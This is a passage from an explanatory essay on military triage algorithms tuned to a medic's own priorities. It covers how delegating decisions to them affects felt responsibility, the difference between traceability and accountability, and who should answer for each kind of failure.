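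An agreed rule would treat the two soldiers alike. Benk and Sokol list delegation, rules, routines and small steps among the strategies people use to avoid working out a hard choice on the spot. A published rule is easier for patients to challenge than a medic's profile, but it fits unusual cases badly and overrides medics who have good reasons to disagree with it. Tuning within common limits is a reasonable compromise because it would limit variation to questions on which the institution has no view.

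A commander also needs to know what the algorithm has ruled out. War on the Rocks (2026), a defence commentary site, describes this problem in target selection. A system presents one "best" target and filters out the alternatives, so a commander may not realise that there was a choice. A tuned triage algorithm could hide a contested priority in the same way. If it recorded both its choice and the best option under a different profile, a commander could at least see afterwards which decisions had depended on the medic's priorities.

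### Deciding in someone's name

A medic who delegates a decision to an algorithm may feel less stressed and less responsible for it. Schelble and colleagues (2026) compared people's reactions to human and AI advisers in ethically hard decisions. People with an AI adviser felt less stress and less responsibility, even though they thought AI advisers performed worse. The study of military scenarios, *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions*, likewise found that participants reported less responsibility when they worked with either AI.

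Participants in these experiments received advice but still made the decision themselves. People might feel even less responsible when an algorithm decides alone. Tuning the algorithm to a medic could counter this, since he may find it harder to disown a choice that follows his own profile. It could also make things worse if he assumed that an algorithm modeled on him didn't need monitoring. Neither study tested a tuned algorithm.

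People's own reports are a poor guide to how independently they decide. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study in which military cadets received advice from a robot or a human, found that many doubted the robot's moral authority, sometimes even when its advice agreed with their own thinking. None mentioned following it blindly. Yet the participants in the military scenarios changed their decisions in response to an AI. A medic could sincerely believe that he judges every case himself while the algorithm influences his decisions.

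Military ethicists disagree about the effects of such technology, and the Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* sets out both positions. Optimists expect it to prevent mistakes that soldiers make with little information and even less time. Pessimists fear a "responsibility gap" that weakens soldiers' moral self-restraint. Both could be right about the same device if it makes fewer mistakes but its users care less about those that remain.

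Defenders of tuned algorithms can point out that a program can store the medic's profile, the target, the scores for each option and the reason one was chosen, while a medic under fire may not remember why he chose as he did. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from the US defence institute DKI APCSS, agrees that human decisions under stress have always been opaque. But it distinguishes traceability, which is being able to reconstruct how a system reached an output, from accountability, which requires a person who must answer for the result. A complete log is useful evidence for an inquiry, but it doesn't establish who is responsible.

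Without an agreement beforehand, the answer may depend on who is looking. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, a study of legal decisions made with AI, notes that observers may blame the human reviewer, the developer, the institution or the AI itself, depending on what they think each contributed. An army could reduce the confusion by assigning each kind of failure to whoever is best placed to prevent it:

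| What went wrong | Who should answer for it |
|---|---|
| The algorithm misread an injury | The developers and the authority that approved its medical skill |
| It followed a target that the law forbids | The authority that set the limits |
| Its profile misrepresented the medic | The people who measured him, and the medic if he had approved the profile |
| It decided a kind of case that nobody had agreed to delegate | Whoever allowed it to, whether medic or commander |

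Accountability can also improve the decisions themselves. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) reports that people were less likely to rely uncritically on automated advice when researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Knowing more about AI didn't reliably help, and in one study of clinical software, people with moderate knowledge of AI were the most likely to rely on the software too much.

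Difficult decisions have no agreed right answer, so an army can't hold a medic accountable for the accuracy of his priorities. It can hold him accountable for reviewing his profile, delegating only the agreed kinds of decision, and reporting choices he could no longer defend. It would have to give him time to do this before and after the emergency, or he would be answering for an algorithm he never had a real chance to check.
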